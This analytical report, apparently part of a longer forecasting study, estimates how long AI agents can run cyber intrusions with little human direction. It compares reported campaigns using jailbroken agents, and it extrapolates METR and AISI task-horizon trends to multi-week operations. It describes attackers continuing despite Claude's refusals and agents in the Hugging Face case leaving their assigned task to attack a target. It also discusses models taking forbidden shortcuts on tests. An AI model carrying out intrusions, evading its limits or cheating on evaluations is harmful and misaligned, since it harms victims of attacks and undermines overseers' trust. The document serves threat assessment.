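Attackers have kept AI in a campaign for much longer by opening a new session whenever they had a task for it. Between 19 March and 21 April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro used Google's Gemini CLI agent in more than 200 sessions to run a small network of infected machines, including eight computers at a dental clinic. He wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs, and Gemini wrote the rest. These findings come from the security company TrendAI, as reported in Help Net Security's *Russian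 cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026).

Three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes held what a new session needed to know. On 23 March, a new session read them and moved the operation to a new server in six minutes. Some traffic kept going to the old server until Gemini noticed and fixed the problem. This is good evidence that short, well-chosen notes can sustain an operation for a month. But eight computers need few notes, and a map of Northmoor's 400 machines would be around 30 times as long. Also, bandcampro was there to notice if the notes were wrong.

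A small group that breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 supervised its models more closely. The hackers gave Claude Code and GPT-4.1 more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands, or about five per prompt. The security company Gambit Security estimates that Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Claude also refused or questioned some requests, so the hackers had to do some of their work twice.

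Midnight Blizzard's eight-month campaign followed the same pattern. *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies who used its AI to attack Ukraine* (Kravchenko, 2026) reports that after stealing software for a drone's machine vision, the hackers spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers. Those days would look quiet from inside the victim's network, which matters for the estimate of active hours.

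How often people step in also depends on how they set up the agent. KV.by, a Belarusian technology site, summarises four campaigns that CrowdStrike tracked between May and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage process with one command and let Claude Code largely decide how to break in. In another, an Indonesian attacker with limited skills occasionally had to prompt the model manually to keep trying. Both compromised government websites, so giving the agent more freedom was convenient but not necessary.

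### Typing speed as evidence

*3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes an attack on a group of British schools from 10 to 19 September 2026. After a failure, the next attempt came within 40 to 101 seconds, whether it changed one word or the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. From this timing, the security company Bitdefender infers that a model handled the retries and a person chose the tasks.

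The model tried to reach the schools' backup software with the wrong login method, as if it had not read the manual, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026). It also repeated a failed command without changing anything. Neither mistake mattered much, and the attackers encrypted 37 of the 47 machines on their list. The timing evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a person pasting in a chatbot's answers might produce similar timing.

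### The cases compared

| Case | Elapsed time | What the agents did | What people did | What went wrong | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Snowball | Over 14 days | Broke into a telecom provider and spread | Set targets and limits in short messages | Blocked attacks, exposed transcripts | Malbear, from the transcripts |
| Vapor Panda | 11 days | Attacked over 200 organisations | Gave instructions at decision points | Many failed routes | CrowdStrike |
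| Kaspersky's case | About 18 days, 3 to 4 with the agent | Mapped the network and took a database | Broke in and set tasks | Security tools detected the activity | Kaspersky |
| July intrusion | 4 days | Ran up to eight agents in twelve waves | Probably chose the target and set up the system | Exposed archive | Dream; Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment |
| Unit 42's case | Under 10 hours | Helped breach a company | Ran the operation | Distinctive traces in Unit 42's later cases | Unit 42 |
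| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Chose the target and attacked it together | Started the test | Agents left their assigned task | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research |
| British schools | 10 days | Retried failed commands | Chose each task | Wrong login method, repeated command | Bitdefender |

### The longest stretch without instructions

An agent's transcripts record when each human message arrived, so the companies that hold them could publish the gaps between messages. Until they do, dividing each campaign's length by its number of sessions, waves or prompts gives a rough upper limit on the average gap. The table adds Aur0ra, a ransomware group. Gambit Security recovered the group's 28 sessions with an agent, according to Moise (2026) in *Hackeri vorbitori de rusă au folosit un agent AI*.

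| Case | Elapsed time | Starts or prompts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | About 75 days | Over 1,000 prompts | Under 2 hours |
| bandcampro | 34 days | Over 200 sessions | 4 hours |
| Operation Snowball | Over 14 days | Over 70 sessions | About 5 hours |
| July intrusion | 4 days | 12 waves | 8 hours |
| Aur0ra | 44 days | 28 sessions | 38 hours |

If a person started every Snowball session and only one ran at a time, the agent averaged at most about five hours of work between human messages. It may occasionally have worked through a night. The intervals include idle time, which is probably most of Aur0ra's 38 hours. The figures would be too low if the software started some sessions or waves by itself.

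That last possibility makes the July intrusion hard to judge. The agents worked alone for about eight hours at a time if a person launched each wave, but they may have done so for four days if the software launched them. Inc. Russia quotes two sceptics. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky thinks the published data show a high degree of automation but don't prove that people were absent at every stage. Denis Kuvshinov of the security company Positive Technologies says the important question is whether a person made decisions after the launch, such as which server to attack next. Dream's description of agents that reordered their own routes favours the longer figure, but no public evidence rules out a person giving them some direction.

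Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 gives the clearest figures for an attack under human control: Claude worked for up to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Kaspersky's case is similar, with five hours of mapping, although the operator may have sent messages during that time. So about six hours of autonomous work is well supported and eight is reasonable, but four days depends on a reading of the July case that experts dispute.

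The Hugging Face attack is the longest stretch with strong evidence that no person was directing it. It could have lasted from just over one day to three days, depending on what time it began and ended. That is roughly in line with GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, but the two figures measure different things because the Zero Energy result came from a single run of one system, while hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

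In October, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop, iTnews reports. He was commenting on attackers who use ARTEX, and the public record supports his claim about them. If he meant all intrusions, the one at Hugging Face is an exception.

### Depth in one network and breadth across many

A large number of victims doesn't show that an agent can sustain a long intrusion. Vapor Panda's controller was active for 264 hours and attacked more than 200 organisations, or about 1.3 hours each if it attacked them one at a time. It worked on several at once, so some received much more. But an agent that forgot everything each night could still do well against 200 separate targets, because a wrong note about one ministry wouldn't affect its attack on the next.

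According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike's researchers similarly say that the agents pursue several routes in parallel, which probably lets one operator try more techniques against more targets than they could manually. Criminals gain from this at least as much as spies. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google saw one group use several agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours.

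A campaign can also last a long time by attacking many targets. Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. In the most prominent campaign, the agents ran on stolen keys to AI models and searched for more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Amazon calling the campaign "self-sustaining". Such a campaign could run for months without any agent remembering earlier weeks, as long as the agents find new keys before the old ones stop working.

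There is less evidence about depth. Snowball is the best example, because the agent stayed with one provider and moved between several of its internal networks. Vapor Panda offers another clue, because ARTEX's planners read 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, about 19 times the total for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. At the 70,000 tokens per call assumed earlier, that would be 20,000 calls, or more than one a minute even if the intrusion had lasted all 11 days.

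So the agents spent far more than 1.3 hours on at least one victim, but it is less clear what they achieved in that time. Planners that share a record of their findings use many tokens rereading much of it on every call, and agents repeating the same work would also use many. ARTEX's shared record should help with coherence, since each agent can look up what the others have found, but the token count alone can't show that it did.

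Getting into 140 other organisations wouldn't help Northmoor's attacker reach the pumps, except by chance through a shared supplier. The nearest published equivalent of that attacker's task is the Snowball agent's two-week run, and the claims about what it achieved are among the least checked.

### How far to trust these accounts

Most of the investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. In its press release about the schools case, Kaspersky says its own products detected the techniques, and CrowdStrike recommends installing security software like its own. Vendors gain from showing both that agents are alarming and that existing products can stop them, so their interests can bias the evidence in either direction. Malbear, a non-profit according to Știrile ProTV, has less to sell but also gains attention from a dramatic discovery.

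Victims seldom provide information about these attacks. Reuters examined some of Aur0ra's files and identified six of the seven companies that, according to Moise, were attacked with the agent's help, but those six didn't answer its questions. Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed to each attack or whether all of them led to theft. Victims in South Korea have disclosed more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank disclosed breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people after an attacker used ARTEX. The FBI puts the total for South Korean financial institutions at about 67,000 people.

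Government warnings and outside sensors provide some independent support, making it very unlikely that the vendors invented the trend. The FBI's alert of 13 November confirms that various attackers are using ARTEX and repeats the figure of under three hours to privileged access. These sources don't confirm how long any one agent worked alone, which matters most for a multi-week campaign.

News coverage also contains errors. TechRadar says ARTEX appeared in the summer of 2025, whereas Help Net Security says it was published in July 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also blames ARTEX for an attack that made the European Commission shut down two staff apps, but gives no dates showing how long the intruders had been inside.

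Many of these cases, including Snowball, the July intrusion, Aur0ra and the South Korean banks, are public only because an attacker left files exposed. CloudSEK, another security company, drew all its findings about an attack on cryptocurrency firms from the operator's working folder. TrendAI (2026) learned about a lone attacker in May the same way. Despite his AI tools, he had only taken over 29 website administrators' accounts, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet.

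Attackers' exposed folders are valuable because they contain transcripts, which a victim's logs don't, but they come from people who couldn't secure their own server. A careful state group may run its agents with better notes and more patience, and its transcripts would never appear online, so the best attackers can probably do more than the known cases show. The transcripts also contain the agents' own claims of success, and anyone who accepts those claims will overstate what the known attackers did.

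Longer cases may be scarce partly because the systems are new. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Mandiant's median time from entry to discovery is 122 days for espionage intrusions, so a campaign that began with either system on 1 September and stayed hidden for the median time would come to light around 1 January 2027. An agent that had worked undetected in a network since the summer would be missing from the public record even if nothing had gone wrong.

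## When could task-horizon trends reach multi-week operations?

The latest agents are too new for a months-long campaign of theirs to have come to light, so a forecast of when such campaigns become likely has to rely on tests. The usual starting point is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If METR's recent trend continues, models will complete tasks of four working weeks 50% of the time from about May 2027 and 80% of the time from about March 2028. Both dates could easily be wrong by a year.

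### From timed humans to a horizon

METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (one very slow attempt affects this less than an ordinary average). For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The model being tested attempts every task six times.

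METR next fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and a controls how steeply success falls as t increases. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is 80 per cent. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours, then a is about 0.84.

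A model with this curve would complete a 60-hour task, the size of the Northmoor campaign, about 25 per cent of the time, and a 160-hour task about 12 per cent of the time. So an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts doesn't have to wait for the 50 per cent horizon to reach 160 hours. But both task lengths are beyond the range that METR's older tasks can measure, and the curve may fall faster at those lengths.

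### Where the measurements run out

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026 with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The problem had been growing for months. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to 160. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated, that it had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

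Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR looks for runs in which an agent passed without doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones and may change the score. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted forbidden shortcuts in 12.6 per cent of AISI's hacking runs. If it did the same on METR's tasks, its horizon could depend on how METR scored those runs. Suppose it honestly solved half of all 16-hour tasks, cheated successfully in a further 12.6 per cent of runs at every length, and had the curve above. Its horizon would be 16 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 22 if METR discarded them, and about 29, nearly double the lowest figure, if METR counted them as successes.

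For an ordinary employer, the lowest is the sensible choice. An intruder might prefer something in between, because attacking the test software to find the answer takes hacking skill, while reading an answer the testers left accessible doesn't help against a network, where no such answer exists.

On 20 November 2026, METR extended its tests to include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design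 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An intrusion requires some skills whose results are easy to check and others that depend on judgement. Developers can automatically check whether a password opens a server, so they can train models on such problems by rewarding success. An agent must use judgement to decide whether a technician has noticed something or whether it is time to stop. A rising task horizon on checkable tasks is therefore better evidence about agents' ability to break in than about their ability to remain unnoticed for weeks.

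### Horizons for hacking

AISI bases its cyber horizons on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Under its test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that task horizons in cyber were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't yet tell whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

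AISI's suite has the same ceiling problem as METR's. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit is a fortieth of the one on The Last Ones. AISI keeps it partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

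Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the task horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

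Early results in this field are a poor baseline. A predecessor of the Lyptus study, described in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), found a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025 and a doubling time of about 5 months. Comparing the two studies' horizons would imply about five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks, a rate neither study found. Most of the apparent jump probably comes from changes in method, since the earlier tests gave each model a single attempt.

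Estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks since 2024 range from 4.7 to 5.7 months, compared with about 4 months for METR's broader set of tasks. The estimates are close, which is mildly reassuring, but all these studies copy METR's approach and test many of the same models, so they may share its errors.

### From 16 hours to four working weeks

Four working weeks are 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability, so reaching that length would take about 3.3 doublings. Estimates of the model's horizon at 80 per cent reliability range from about 3.1 hours to the 4 hours given in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay. Starting from 3.1 hours, reaching 160 hours would take about 5.7 doublings.

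The table uses three doubling times. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. AISI's analysis of METR's 80 per cent horizons gives 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 with it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the original estimate of about 7 months, for models since 2019. The table's dates are counted from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

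| Starting point | Doublings to 160 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | 3.3 | 10 months (January 2027) | 13 months (May 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | 5.7 | 17 months (August 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |

A cyber-specific calculation gives similar dates. Mythos Preview solved every long task in AISI's suite, so we assume that its 80 per cent cyber horizon was 12 hours, the length of the longest task. Reaching 160 hours would then take 3.7 doublings, which is 18 months at AISI's February rate (autumn 2027) or 30 months at its November rate (autumn 2028).

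The starting values are less certain than the doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times are off by as much as skilled people differ from one another, every horizon shifts up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate. Counting the attempts at which humans failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because it makes the tasks look harder for people. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could change, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

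### The price of reliability

The half-life formula assumes that an agent's risk of failing stays constant as it works, which makes the 50 per cent horizon ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80 per cent one. Measured ratios have been larger. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's o3 are 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. Mythos Preview's ratio is at least 5.2 if its 80 per cent horizon is 3.1 hours.

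A model fails more often on short tasks than its 50 per cent horizon suggests. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would imply a 5.2-hour horizon at 80 per cent, but the actual value is closer to three hours. The gap widens at higher reliability standards. The next table extends a curve of the type METR uses, which passes through 16 hours at 50 per cent and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent.

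| Required success rate | Horizon, constant risk | Horizon, METR's type of curve | Months from METR's type of curve to 160 hours, at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 13 |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 23 |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours | 28 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 45 |

The bottom row is little more than a guess. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. But it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar. If so, an attacker who needs 99 per cent reliability would have to wait until about the end of 2029, more than two and a half years longer than one who needs only 50 per cent.

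The 50 per cent success rate also doesn't apply evenly to every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If networks divide in the same way, a model would be far more dependable against some of them than its horizon suggests, and retrying would be useless against others. The attacker may not know which kind of network it faces until the attempt is over.

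How much reliability matters depends on who bears the consequences of failure. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a system that succeeds on 16-hour tasks half the time is transformative for a researcher who reviews the output and keeps only the good results, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Thieves who attack many companies at once are much like the researcher, while an attacker who needs to get into one particular utility is closer to the company.

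### Will the doubling time hold?

Growth in task horizons could also slow. In *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, the writer put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The writer argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success), and that this share can't keep growing so fast once it is large.

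So far there is little sign of a slowdown. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results in December, AISI wrote that there was no evidence the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down.

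AI might speed the trend up by helping to build its successors. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in previous years, and that using AI in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace.

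A gradual change in the doubling time only slightly changes when the 50 per cent horizon reaches 160 hours. If every doubling takes four months, the 50 per cent horizon reaches 160 hours in 13 months and the 80 per cent horizon in 23. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the figures are 12 and 18 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer, they are 15 and 29. So for the next year or so, the uncertainty about today's horizon matters more than whether AI will speed up its own development.

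### Why attackers may not need a 160-hour horizon

Real campaigns may involve much less than four weeks of work. Northmoor took 60 hours of active operator time. If the 50 per cent horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 60 hours in late November 2026, 80 hours (the low estimate for a six-month campaign) in January 2027, and 3,520 hours (the high estimate) in November 2028.

An attacker can also split the work up. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could do them side by side. Parts of an intrusion can be divided in the same way, such as checking 400 machines for known weaknesses. The work at Northmoor came in four stretches of 14, 20, 10 and 16 hours. On the curve used above, an agent has about a 25 per cent chance of completing all 60 hours in a single attempt. If it can save its progress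 after each stretch and try each one up to three times, its chance rises to about 61 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent and a failure does no lasting damage.

Measured horizons also depend on token budgets. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with ten million tokens instead of two million. That is as much as ten months of progress at the study's own rate. Some of the gain may come from retrying the failed tasks, but an attacker can retry too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used seven times as many tokens as those reruns allowed.

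### Why a 160-hour horizon may not be enough

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

METR's human hours also aren't quite the same as an operator's hours. Its contractors, like new employees, have little background knowledge of the task, so they probably take longer than someone who does such work every day. If experienced intruders work three times as fast as METR's contractors, Northmoor's 60 hours correspond to 180 on METR's scale. That adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

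METR's tasks have no opponent, and an agent that ruins one attempt starts the next with a clean copy of the task. This objection matters more than the others because a longer horizon doesn't automatically resolve it. In the earlier example, irrecoverable errors alone capped the intruder's chance of success at 22 per cent, however few other mistakes it made. Newer models might also be more careful, but METR's tasks don't reward care, so its trend isn't evidence that they are.

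Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents perform much worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Predicting METR's measure from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores gives a horizon of roughly 9 hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. If the 80 per cent horizon started at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours only in late 2029.

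The essay also finds that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Progress on real work may therefore be faster for attackers who can tolerate failure than for those who can't.

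Those figures cover AI research, and it is unclear which parts of that research an intrusion resembles. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Checking each week that a foothold still works is more like monitoring. Working out how three unfamiliar grid programs behave, as the attackers in Ukraine had to, is probably more like the harder research tasks, and a few such jobs could hold up a campaign even if a model handles the other steps easily.
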